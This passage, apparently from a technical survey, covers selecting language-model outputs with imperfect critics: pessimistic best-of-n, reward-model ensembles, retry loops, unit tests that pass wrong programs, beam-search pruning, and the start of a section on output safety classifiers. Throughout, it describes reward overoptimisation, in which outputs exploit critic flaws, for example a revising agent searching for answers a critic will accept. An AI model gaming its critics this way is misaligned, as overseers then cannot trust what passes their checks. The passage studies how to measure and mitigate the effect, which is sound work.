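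Making the predictor more accurate does not always make it better at detecting unusual answers. When Yu and colleagues gave P the same architecture as the reward model's own layers, its prediction error halved, but accuracy with 512 candidates on GSM8K, the grade-school maths benchmark, was 78% to 80% instead of 81% to 82%. They think the larger predictor had also learned to predict the features of unusual answers. The choice of features mattered more. When the features came from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 75%.

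Caution is also likely to miss flaws that are only moderately rare. If 1% of the generator's answers have a flaw that the critic overrates, about 50 of the 5,000 training answers have it, so P may learn to predict their features. Caution also gives no penalty to a wrong answer that looks entirely ordinary.

### What the theorem assumes

Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-n in a simplified linear model. The proof relies on these assumptions:

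- Each answer to a given prompt is a vector drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero.
- True quality is a linear function of that vector and depends only on a few relevant directions.
- The reward model is linear too. It is exactly right about the relevant directions, but it also gives weight to irrelevant ones.
- The relevant and irrelevant parts of an answer are independent.
- The predictor trains only on data that lie in the relevant directions, so its error shows how far an answer extends in the irrelevant ones.

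Let a² be the variance in scores that comes from the relevant directions and b² the variance that comes from the irrelevant ones. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n selects, as a fraction of the average quality of the best candidate, is then

1 / √(1 + b²/a²)

If the two variances are equal, the fraction is 71% at every N. With caution and a large enough λ, the shortfall from the best candidate has an upper limit that doesn't depend on N. The best candidate's quality grows roughly as √(log N), so the shortfall becomes negligible in comparison as N increases.

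It can take a very large number of candidates, N, for the guarantee for caution to overtake best-of-n. This happens at about 200 candidates with one irrelevant direction and equal variances, but takes millions with four irrelevant directions. Caution may do better in practice than this bound.

The model also leaves out the overoptimisation that caution is meant to prevent. Best-of-N loses a constant fraction of the available quality in the model, but its true quality still rises with N. In the experiments, the predictor trained on the generator's own answers, which also vary in irrelevant ways. The theorem is best read as an illustration of why prediction error can work as a penalty.

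### Results with 512 candidates

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST DeBERTa, a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, as the critic. The predictor was trained only on answers to GSM8K problems, so the other two benchmarks were outside its training distribution. MATH-500 has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard has difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N up to 512, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

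| Candidates ranked by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |
| Both (caution) | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

On GSM8K, caution cut the decline from nearly 8 points to 1.5, and its peak was 3.3 points above that of the reward model alone. Comparing the peaks is fairer, since a designer who used the reward model alone could have stopped at the best N. By contrast, InferenceTimePessimism only roughly matched tuned best-of-n in its own GSM8K tests.

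On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, the best results came from ignoring the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% as N grew. It would have stayed flat if the scores had been unrelated to correctness, so the highest scores were strong evidence that an answer was wrong. Mixing such scores with any useful signal makes the signal worse. Yu and colleagues similarly attribute the problem to the reward model responding mostly to superficial signs of quality on problems much harder than its training data.

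The penalty's success by itself is harder to explain, because it contains no direct information about correctness. Formatting is probably part of the reason. The prompts specified a format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues found that the reward model often gave higher scores to long answers that ignored this instruction. In one example, it ranked a wrong, badly formatted answer first out of 1,000, and caution moved that answer to 996th. They note that the penalty filters out badly formatted answers even when used alone. A simple format check might therefore provide some of the same benefit, but their comparisons don't include one. The comparisons also leave out majority voting, another way to favour typical answers.

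These results are weak evidence about stronger critics. Yu and colleagues also tried two newer Skywork reward models of similar size on GSM8K, but both did worse than OASST, and they didn't test caution with a large reward model. ARMO-RM, a stronger critic, still helped at 8,192 candidates in the GSM8K tests by Huang and colleagues. With a critic like that, there is little decline for a penalty to prevent, and a strong penalty could easily do harm. Caution might still help on unfamiliar kinds of question, where even a good critic may fail, but that would need a separate test.

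### Ensembles of critics

An ensemble measures unfamiliarity by how much the scores of several critics differ. The critics are trained on similar comparisons, so they tend to give similar scores to answers like those in the data. Training does much less to make their scores match on other answers, where the scores may depend on chance factors such as the random starting values of the critics' parameters. Some robot shields use disagreement between world models in the same way.

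*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to combine the ensemble members' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance. The table applies these rules to three invented answers, with λ = 0.5.

| Answer | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
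| Bad, overrated by one member | 4.5, 1.0, 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Bad, overrated by all members | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

Between the first two answers, the mean picks the bad one and both pessimistic rules pick the good one. Every rule picks the third answer if it is available.

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, and used a much larger reward model as the gold judge. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. With reward models of 44 million parameters, ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model, and by about 75% when 25% of the training labels were wrong. Neither pessimistic rule showed any overoptimisation, but averaging the models' scores did when the labels were noisy.

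A reward model's scores have no fixed zero point, so one member of an ensemble may score every answer 10 points lower than the others. The minimum would then always come from that member, and the ensemble would behave like a single critic. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, recommends a training term that keeps every member's scores centred on zero. Designers can also subtract each member's average score for the prompt before combining the scores.

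Running five critics takes about five times as much compute as running one, but some alternatives need less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a generator trained against one reward model with three output layers got gold scores similar to those of a generator trained against three separate reward models. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for a single reward model that outputs a distribution over scores instead of one number.

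*RewardUQ* tested several methods, including ensembles of small output layers, ensembles of lightly fine-tuned models, and a Bayesian method that needs only one output layer. None was best throughout, and the size and previous training of the underlying model mattered more than the choice of method. The comparison measured accuracy and calibration on fixed pairs of answers, so it doesn't show which method holds up best under selection.

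### Why ensemble members share errors

The third answer in the example shows the main weakness of ensembles. Every member can learn the same false rule from the data, such as "longer answers are always better", and they will then agree on a score that is too high for a very long answer.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this matters. Suppose each of J members has errors with variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. The error in the mean score then has variance

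σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

This is the variance that J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent members would give. If ρ is 0.5, five members are worth about 1.7 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth less than 2. Afrin and Shihab tested four real reward models and estimated that they were worth about 1.5 independent ones. That estimate may be too low, because they estimated true quality with another learned judge, and they prove that random error in such a judge cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the members.

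They also prove that no analysis of the members' scores can reveal shared errors. Each score is the sum of true quality and an error. If every member overrates an answer by one point, the scores are the same as if the answer were one point better and every member had scored it correctly. Only outside evidence, such as an answer key or expert labels, can distinguish the two cases. Low disagreement therefore shows that the members score an answer similarly, but not that they score it correctly.

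According to Afrin and Shihab's summary, Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues had already found in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it, because all members share some errors. Ensembles whose members already differed before reward-model training worked better than those whose members differed only in that training. Coste and colleagues' five models were of the second, less diverse kind, since they all started from the same pretrained model.

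Recent evidence for the pessimistic rules is weak. Afrin and Shihab used a very small generator (360 million parameters) to write 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K test problems. Five reward models then chose among the answers.

| Rule | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Best single critic, chosen on other problems | 9 of 120 |
| Mean | 12 of 120 |
| Minimum | 13 of 120 |
| Mean minus a spread penalty | 13 of 120 |

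Using five critics beat the average single critic by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). But the pessimistic rules beat the plain mean by only one problem. The test could hardly have detected a modest difference, because only 3% of the generator's answers were correct. With 32 candidates, it also involved far less selection than the experiments by Coste and colleagues, where the mean failed.

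For now, the mean of a few diverse critics is a reasonable default for small n. The minimum or a spread penalty makes more sense for large n or noisy labels. In either case, adding a critic with a different base model and different training data is better than adding another copy of the same one.

### Best-of-Tails

Best-of-Tails, from Hsu and colleagues, also varies how pessimistic the system is, but for each prompt instead of each answer. It uses only the candidates' scores, which it first rescales to run from 0 to 1.

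The method estimates how the scores behave near the maximum. Let gᵢ be the gap between 1 and the i-th highest score. With N candidates and K equal to about √N, the tail estimate is

κ = average of log(g₍K+1₎ / gᵢ) over the K highest-scoring candidates

A setting called α then depends on κ:

α = 1 + κ / (κ + κ₀)

Hsu and colleagues set κ₀ to the median of κ over many prompts, so α is 1.5 for a typical prompt. The system picks a candidate at random, with probability proportional to

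(1 + (α − 1) · score/τ)^(1/(α − 1))

where τ is a temperature. As α approaches 1, this becomes soft best-of-n, which strongly favours the highest scores. At α = 2, the weight rises in a straight line with the score.

The argument for this rule is that strong selection is needed to find high scores when they are rare. When many candidates already score close to the maximum, which is what Hsu and colleagues mean by a heavy tail, strong selection gains little and increases exposure to the critic's errors. A single candidate much closer to the maximum than the others also raises κ and makes the system more cautious.

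Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on GSM8K, competition maths, college-level maths and chemistry questions, and open-ended requests. They used four generators and four critics of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters, with up to 1,024 candidates. Ordinary and soft best-of-n often got worse at large N. Best-of-Tails beat both, as well as InferenceTimePessimism, in some combinations, such as Mistral-7B with a 2-billion-parameter critic on competition maths. In others, it only matched the better of the two extremes.

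The comparison may be unfair to InferenceTimePessimism. That method gives no weight to answers below a cutoff, but the formula that Hsu and colleagues give for it has no cutoff and selects answers in proportion to their scores. The straight-line version of Best-of-Tails also lacks a cutoff. With the five scores from the earlier example (0.30, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90) and τ = 0.1, this version returns the top answer 28% of the time, compared with 20% for random choice and 60% for InferenceTimePessimism with β = 0.1. If the experiments followed the formula as written, they would make InferenceTimePessimism look more conservative than it is.

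Gui and colleagues tried to predict harm from the spread of top scores and failed, which is another reason to doubt that scores alone can show when pessimism is necessary. Hsu and colleagues add that the tail estimate can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates and inaccurate when the scores form several separate clusters. Best-of-Tails is therefore hard to recommend for the small values of n that many systems use.

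### When the unusual answer is the good one

An answer can be unfamiliar because it is unusually good. The predictor may not distinguish a short proof by an unexpected route from nonsense. Disagreement between critics also doesn't show which of them is right. Yu and colleagues criticise InferenceTimePessimism for holding back good answers that are slightly out of distribution, but the same criticism applies to caution.

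Whether a penalty helps depends on how good the unfamiliar answers are on average. Suppose an unfamiliar answer scores 0.9 and a familiar one scores 0.7, and the familiar answer's score is accurate. If unfamiliar answers that score 0.9 have an average true quality of 0.8, the correct penalty is 0.1, and any penalty above 0.2 makes the system choose the worse option. If their average true quality is 0.4, the penalty must be more than 0.2 to prevent a bad choice. The penalty that maximises average quality is the amount by which the critic overrates such answers on average. A larger penalty is justified when some of the unfamiliar answers could be dangerous.

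Penalties are most likely to do harm on hard problems, where typical answers are wrong and the generator only occasionally finds the right approach. The MATH-500 results are mild evidence against this, because favouring familiar answers helped there even though accuracy never reached 14%. But formatting may explain some of that gain. Yu and colleagues tested caution only on questions with right and wrong answers, so their results give no evidence about requests for an original story or a new research idea, where unfamiliarity may be part of what the user wants.

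The penalty is also a proxy, and selecting too strongly on it can lower accuracy. Ranking by the penalty alone returns the most predictable of all N candidates, which is an extreme choice when N is large. On all three benchmarks, the accuracy of this ranking at 512 candidates was 0.8 to 1.7 points below its peak.

### Tuning the penalty

The designer can tune λ on the pool of answers from a gold-judge test, without generating new ones. The designer computes the penalty for every answer once, re-sorts the pool for each trial value of λ, and plots true quality against n as before. The judge may have to score some answers that re-sorting moves near the top.

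Yu and colleagues did this on GSM8K. They treated the setting as a mixing weight, where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone.

| Weight on the penalty | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | 71.2% |
| 0.2 | 79.5% | 72.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| 0.6 | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| 0.8 | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| 1 | 81.3% | 79.8% |

A mixing weight of 0.8 corresponds to λ = 4 in the original formula, because the penalty counts four times as much as the score. The appendix gives the weight for the main experiments as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another, but the main results are much closer to those for 0.8.

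These values suit one weak critic on one benchmark. λ should be smaller for a more reliable critic, and the best value can differ between kinds of prompt, so it makes sense to tune λ separately for each major kind. If the penalty alone beats every mixture on one kind of prompt, it is better to replace or retrain the critic for those prompts. MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard may be such cases, but Yu and colleagues report only one mixture for each.

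The most direct sign that the penalty weight λ is too high is that the adjusted scores select worse answers than the raw scores at small n. With four or eight candidates, selection has usually not begun to overoptimise against a decent critic, so the penalty has little to fix.

At larger n, the designer can have the gold judge compare the old and new winners on the prompts where the penalty changed the winner. If the old winners are better more often, the penalty is removing good answers. The other prompts can be skipped because they would all be ties. The test still needs a fair number of changed winners, because even with 120 of them, a split of 70 to 50 could still be chance.

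Another check uses answers known to be good but unusual, such as experts' solutions by uncommon methods. The designer adds one to each prompt's candidates and counts how often it wins with and without the penalty. If these answers often win on raw scores and almost never on adjusted ones, the penalty that protects the system is also making it reject some of its best answers.

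## Rejecting and resampling until a check accepts

A veto can also drive a retry loop, in which a generator proposes answers until a yes-or-no critic accepts one, and the system returns that answer. Coding tools often use unit tests as the critic, running each proposed program on a few inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones.

### The share of accepted answers that are good

Suppose the generator gives a good answer with probability q. The critic accepts a good answer with probability t and a bad one with probability a, its false acceptance rate. One attempt then yields an accepted good answer with probability q · t and an accepted bad one with probability (1 − q) · a. The share of accepted answers that are good is therefore

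q · t / (q · t + (1 − q) · a)

The table uses a critic that accepts 90% of good answers.

| Generator's success rate (q) | False acceptance rate (a) | Accepted answers that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2% | 98% |
| 5% | 2% | 70% |
| 5% | 10% | 32% |

The critic is equally accurate in the first two rows, but it accepts more bad answers on harder questions because the generator produces more. In the last row, the bad answers are also out of distribution for the critic, so it accepts more of them. The two problems often occur together because questions that are hard for a generator are often unlike those in the critic's training data.

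The odds that an accepted answer is good equal the generator's own odds, q/(1 − q), multiplied by t/a, which is the critic's contribution. That ratio is 45 in the first two rows and 9 in the last. If q is 5% and the target is for 95% of accepted answers to be good, the ratio has to be about 360, which means a false acceptance rate of 0.25%. Showing with 95% confidence that a critic is that strict requires testing it on about 1,200 bad answers and finding that it accepts none.

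*NOVA* (2026) describes the same effect in systems that search for new discoveries. As valid new candidates become rarer, even a small false acceptance rate can make most of the newly accepted results invalid.

### What more attempts change

More attempts at a question leave this share unchanged because each attempt is a fresh draw, as when a system picks at random among accepted candidates. They only make it more likely that the critic accepts something. If a single attempt passes with probability s = q · t + (1 − q) · a, the chance of an acceptance within K attempts is 1 − (1 − s)^K. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of returning a good answer is this probability times the share from the formula above.

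For the second row of the table, s is 6.4%.

| Maximum attempts (K) | Something passes | A good answer passes first | A bad answer passes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 4.5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 48.4% | 34.0% | 14.4% |
| 50 | 96.3% | 67.7% | 28.6% |
| No limit | 100% | 70.3% | 29.7% |

With unlimited attempts, the loop takes 16 attempts on average and makes each passing answer, whether good or bad, 16 times as common, a KL divergence of 2.7 nats. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses the term "verifier gain" for the improvement over the generator's own accuracy when attempts are unlimited. Here the gain is 65 percentage points, and it falls to 27 if the false acceptance rate rises to 10%.

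False rejections do much less harm in a loop. If a stricter threshold halves both t and a, the share of good answers stays the same and the loop takes twice as many attempts. Without retries, though, a false rejection loses a good answer. Iyengar analysed a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, where a language model rated each proposed fix. With one attempt per issue, the agent alone resolved 32.5%. Discarding fixes rated below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%.

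The calculation assumes that the generator learns nothing from a rejection. An agent that reads the critic's objections and edits its answer until it passes is searching for answers the critic will accept, so the critic's false acceptance rate may rise with every attempt. A designer who allows such revisions should measure *a* on revised answers.

### Unit tests that let wrong programs through

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early and clear account of this ceiling in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with unit tests. The original tests served as the critic, and the much larger set of tests from the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, served as the gold judge. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

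The task in one HumanEval problem is to return the positive numbers in a list. A model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer, and the program passed because the original tests contained only integers. On 70 of 150 HumanEval problems and 128 of 321 MBPP problems, more than 10% of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For many of the weaker models, a program that had passed the tests was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, and more retries could not change that. The models are now old, but the argument applies to any pair of generators where the weaker one's accuracy with unlimited retries is below the stronger one's single-attempt accuracy.

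Stroebl and colleagues call the share of passing programs that are wrong the false positive rate. This is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong programs that pass, which moves in the opposite direction as models get stronger. In the same HumanEval data, Iyengar found that 1.5% of wrong programs passed for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o, likely because a strong model's mistakes are subtler.

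The two findings are compatible because strong models make fewer mistakes. Suppose the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the check accepts every correct program. With those false acceptance rates, 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

A designer who upgrades the generator therefore can't assume the old value of a still holds. If the critic gives scores, adjusting the threshold may be enough. Iyengar compared two Llama models on maths problems, using 19 reward models as critics. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often than the smaller model's for 16 of the 19 critics. When he set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would produce. Unit tests have no threshold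 to adjust, so the remedy is to write better tests.

### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The share of good answers, q, stays constant over repeated attempts at one question, but it falls over repeated attempts at a mix of questions. The generator answers most easy questions within an attempt or two, so later attempts are mainly at hard questions, where q is low.

Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval. The generator succeeds 87% of the time on easy problems, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. All correct programs pass the check, and so do a quarter of the wrong ones. The table follows from those numbers.

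| Attempt | Problems with their first acceptance on this attempt | Share of those acceptances that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 84% |
| 2 | 15% | 58% |
| 3 | 7% | 42% |
| 5 | 3% | 38% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern in maths. Human experts re-checked accepted answers and found more false acceptances on problems where the generator had needed more attempts. Language models acting as judges underestimated the issue.

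These shares determine when the loop should stop. Suppose a good answer is worth 1, an accepted bad answer is worth −c, and returning nothing is worth 0. Another attempt is worthwhile only if the share of good answers among those accepted on that attempt is above c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the share must exceed 50%, so in the table the loop should stop after two attempts. With c = 4 it should stop after one, and with c = 10 the system should not use this generator at all.

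Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best cap on the number of attempts, using 200 programs per HumanEval problem. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they tested. Across the range of penalties they considered, it was often below 10. When the penalty was low, the best cap varied widely between models, because the share of wrong programs rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B and only gradually for the Code Llama models. The researchers could not explain this difference. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the only reason to stop is to save computation.

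### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Even an answer key can accept a flawed solution to a maths problem, because it checks only the final answer and a solution can reach the right number through faulty reasoning. This matters if a student will read the solution or a developer will train a model on it.

In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions whose final answers matched the key. The annotators looked for missing steps, logical errors, miscalculations and misunderstood concepts, and ignored slips that didn't matter. The problems, in increasing order of difficulty, were 100 from MATH500, 90 from the AIME competition and 100 from an Olympiad-level collection. General-purpose Llama models and maths-specialised Qwen models generated the solutions.

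Drawing more solutions and selecting among them generally raised accuracy, both by the key and by the annotators' standard, but the gap between the two measures persisted at every number of samples. Among solutions that matched the key, flawed ones were more common on harder problem sets and from general models. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate of flawed solutions than Llama 3.1 70B, which more often skipped steps or relied on unjustified assumptions.

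The problem was worst when a question counted as solved if any of its N solutions matched the key. A developer who samples until a solution matches and then trains on it is in the same situation. Adding a language model to look for flawed reasoning would have helped little, because even GPT-4o was poor at finding the errors that people found.

The annotated sets were small, and Wang and colleagues did not test the models that now dominate maths benchmarks, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. The rates they found may not hold for those models. The study does show that an answer key is a gold judge only for final answers.

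### Thresholds compared with best-of-n

A critic that gives scores can either accept samples above a threshold in a retry loop or rank the samples in best-of-n. The choice depends on its ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate for each threshold. A threshold that accepts everything lies in the top right corner, and stricter thresholds lie further towards the bottom left.

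Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that for any one question with right and wrong answers, the accuracy of both methods depends only on q and this curve. If a higher score never makes an answer less likely to be right, the curve is concave, rising steeply at first and then flattening, and a threshold does at least as well as best-of-n for the same average number of attempts.

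Suppose a yes-or-no critic accepts 90% of right answers (t) and 10% of wrong ones (a), and the generator is right 20% of the time. The retry loop needs 3.8 attempts on average, and 69% of its answers are right. Best-of-4, which picks at random among the accepted candidates, or among all four if the critic accepts none, gets 49% right. The loop does better because it stops at the first accepted candidate and uses the saved attempts on runs where the first few are rejected. Best-of-n needs 16 candidates to reach 69%.

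Dorner and colleagues tested this on GSM8K and MATH500 with a small Qwen model as the generator and two larger ones as critics. They capped the loop at 25 attempts and counted a problem as wrong if none passed. For the same average number of attempts, the threshold was more accurate on both benchmarks, and the gap closed as that average grew.

The loop has to make its attempts one after another, while best-of-n can draw all its candidates at once. The number of attempts also varies, and in the example above about one run in 20 needs more than 10. If a system draws a fixed number of candidates anyway, the loop's advantage disappears and the ranking becomes useful. In Iyengar's SWE-bench data, with two or more fixes per issue, submitting the highest-rated fix resolved more issues than picking at random from the fixes above a threshold, for every threshold he tried.

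He also found that ranking did worse than picking at random from accepted answers on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The answer with the highest combined score from a group of critics was right about 43% of the time, while a random pick from the answers that a single language-model judge accepted was right 46% to 49% of the time. The combined score did far better than the judges on MATH-500, so both methods are worth testing on each kind of question.

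The guarantee does not hold when the ROC curve is not concave. The critic that overrated one answer in a thousand has such a curve, which starts out flat because at its strictest thresholds the critic accepts only flawed answers. Dorner and colleagues show that for questions with right and wrong answers, best-of-n can get worse with more candidates only if the curve is not concave.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) adds a limit on how far the output may drift from the generator. A plain retry loop can break that limit because it multiplies the probability of every passing answer by 1/s. The paper's alternative sometimes returns an answer that the critic rejected, which keeps the drift within the limit and takes fewer attempts. With a loose limit, the two methods are identical. The analysis therefore changes little for most designers, and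 a system that uses its critic to block dangerous answers couldn't adopt the alternative.

### Why a few attempts don't predict many

We can predict little from small experiments about how a critic will perform at high compute, because accuracy depends on a different end of the ROC curve in each case, and the shape of one end puts almost no constraint on the other. With few attempts per question, the threshold has to be lax, so accuracy depends on the top right of the curve. A system that makes many attempts can use a strict threshold, and its accuracy then depends on the bottom left.

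Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and two critics each have a threshold that rejects half the wrong answers and none of the right ones. At that threshold, each gives 33% accuracy with an average of 1.7 attempts. The first critic's scores don't separate the remaining right answers from the wrong ones, so a stricter threshold requires more attempts without raising accuracy. The second critic also has a stricter threshold that accepts 50% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, which gives 93% accuracy with an average of 9.3 attempts. An experiment limited to an average of 1.7 attempts would not reveal this difference.

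In general, if the curve leaves the origin with slope m, accuracy with unlimited attempts approaches

m · q / (m · q + 1 − q)

for both thresholds and best-of-n. The slope is 2 for the first critic and 50 for the second. Dorner and colleagues prove that results up to any given number of attempts are usually compatible with no further improvement and with eventual perfection, even if the curve is known to be concave. Without concavity, accuracy could also fall to zero. They saw a milder version on GSM8K, where critics with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at low compute and a noticeable gap opened later.

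A designer can measure the strict end of the curve directly by scoring a large pool of labelled answers and counting how many good and bad ones pass a strict threshold. If the threshold accepts 1% of answers, a pool of 1,000 yields only about 10, so the pool needs several thousand answers.

The designer should also measure acceptance rates separately for different kinds of question. On GPQA, Iyengar used acceptance rates averaged over all questions to predict that making nine judge calls per answer instead of one would give a gain of 10 percentage points with 64 candidates. The actual gain was 4.8 points. The averages were misleading because the judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question.

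### Pruning partial solutions

Some systems apply the critic before an answer is complete. In beam search, the generator writes the first step of a solution K times, and the critic keeps the b versions it scores highest. The generator continues each in K/b ways, the critic again keeps the best b, and so on until b solutions are complete. If the critic is good, little computation goes into solutions that have already gone wrong.

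A critic's mistakes accumulate in this procedure. If it keeps at least one correct path 95% of the time at each step, and its errors at different steps are independent, a correct path survives ten steps only about 60% of the time. Once the critic cuts every correct path, later steps can't bring one back. A retry loop can recover from this because each attempt starts from the beginning. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* describes how seemingly harmless errors can grow into catastrophic failures during generation, and studies whether backtracking to earlier steps can help.

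In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared beam search with plain repeated sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They used two 7-billion-parameter generators and two kinds of critic, a process reward model and a value model. The value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one completed solution was right.

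When each method completed only one solution, search clearly beat repeated sampling, with a lead of more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the process reward model. At 16 solutions search was behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points worse. On MATH with the value model, repeated sampling overtook search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Search fell behind even though the comparison favoured it, since it generated eight candidates for every path it kept.

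To measure performance on unfamiliar problems, they left one of MATH's five difficulty levels out of the training data and tested on that level. The table shows search's coverage minus repeated sampling's, in percentage points, for one of the generators.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
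| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 4, left out of training | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, left out of training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

At 32 solutions, search did worse on the unfamiliar problems in every comparison. The difference was 6 to 9 points for the value model but only 1 to 2 for the process model, which was already doing very badly. Difficulty mattered more than unfamiliarity. The generators also trained without the missing level, so the critics may not explain the whole difference.

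The value model's pruning caused most of the search failures. Yu, Li and Wang examined problems that the search failed to solve, and completed the discarded partial solutions several times to see whether any could succeed. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and benchmark, the value model had at some step discarded every path that could still reach the right answer. Generating more candidates per step didn't help and sometimes reduced coverage.

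These results overstate the benefit of repeated sampling when nothing can identify the right answer. A set of 32 solutions that includes a correct one is valuable if a proof checker or a thorough test suite can find it, but much of the advantage may disappear if the same weak critic has to choose.

### Caps, fallbacks, second checks and lighter pruning

The designer should set the retry cap from a labelled trial. This involves running the loop on representative questions, recording the attempt on which each answer passed, and having a gold judge check the accepted answers. The cap is the last attempt at which the share of accepted answers that are good is still above c/(1 + c). Where wrong answers do little harm, the budget sets the cap instead. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping each problem at its first acceptance used 5% to 25% less of the budget with about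 the same success. Spending the savings on unsolved problems raised success by about half a percentage point, but that policy ignores the harm from false acceptances, which are most common on those problems.

A loop that reaches its cap needs a fallback. Returning one of the rejected answers is rarely sensible. If 5% of proposals are good, and the check accepts 90% of good proposals and 2% of bad ones, only about one rejected answer in 200 is good. Better options are to say that no answer was found, to ask a person, or to switch to a stronger generator. If 50% of the stronger generator's proposals are good, the share of accepted answers that are good rises from 70% to 98%, provided its mistakes are no more likely to pass.

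A second check is the most direct way to raise the limit on the share of returned answers that are good. Suppose a second critic accepts 90% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and the system returns only answers that both critics accept. If their errors are independent, the share at q = 5% rises from 70% to 96%, and the average number of attempts rises from 16 to 24. If the second critic instead accepts half of the bad answers that passed the first, the share rises only to 81%.

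Learned critics often share errors to at least that extent. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language-model judges on MATH-500 answers and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the judges. Replacing one call with the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised acceptance of wrong answers from 51% to 53% and of right answers from 93% to 96%, and success barely changed. On GPQA the judges shared fewer errors, and the same procedure reduced acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter. As with ensembles, a second check adds most when it works differently from the first, as when code is run after a language model has read it.

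In search, the simplest precaution is to prune less. Beam search makes sense when the budget covers only a few complete solutions. Beyond a crossover at between 4 and 16 solutions in the two cases described above, repeated sampling found more correct solutions with less computation. Designers who still want to search can choose the surviving paths partly at random. Yu, Li and Wang tried this with the value model, giving higher-scoring paths a better chance of survival. At individual selection steps, the search kept a viable path more often, by up to 2 percentage points on GSM8K and up to 12 on the unfamiliar MATH problems. One setting that did well on the unfamiliar problems was close to choosing uniformly at random, which suggests that the critic's ranking was making selection worse there. They did not test whether these gains led to more solved problems.

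## Running output safety classifiers when the traffic changes

An output safety classifier usually judges an answer once, just before the user sees it. A false rejection therefore results in an unnecessary refusal, whereas in a retry loop it only leads to another attempt. If the classifier accepts an unsafe answer, the user sees it and harm can follow. Developers choose the balance between these errors on a fixed set of examples, and the error rates they measure there hold only while live traffic resembles those examples.

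### Training a classifier and setting its threshold

Developers typically fine-tune a language model on labelled examples to score how likely an answer is to be harmful. They then use separate examples to choose a threshold, and the system blocks every answer that scores above it.

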